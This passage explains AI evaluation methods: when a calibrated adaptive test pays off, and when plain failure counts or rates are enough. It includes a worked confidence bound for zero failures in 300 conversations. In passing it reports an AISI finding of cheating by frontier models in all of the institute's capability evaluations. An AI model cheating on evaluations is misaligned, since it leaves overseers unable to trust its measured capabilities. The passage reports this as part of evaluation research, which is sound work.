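Once a calibration exists, using it requires few resources. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest short adaptive tests for comparing versions of a model during training, or checking the effects of a new system prompt or minor update.

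For some claims, a plain count or rate is enough. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and that claim needs only one confirmed case in each. A developer that fixes a bug can compare failure rates on the same suite before and after the fix. If the items are a random sample of the conversations that matter, the failure rate estimates the quantity of interest without θ. A team that finds no failures in 300 such conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, provided the judge would have caught any failures.
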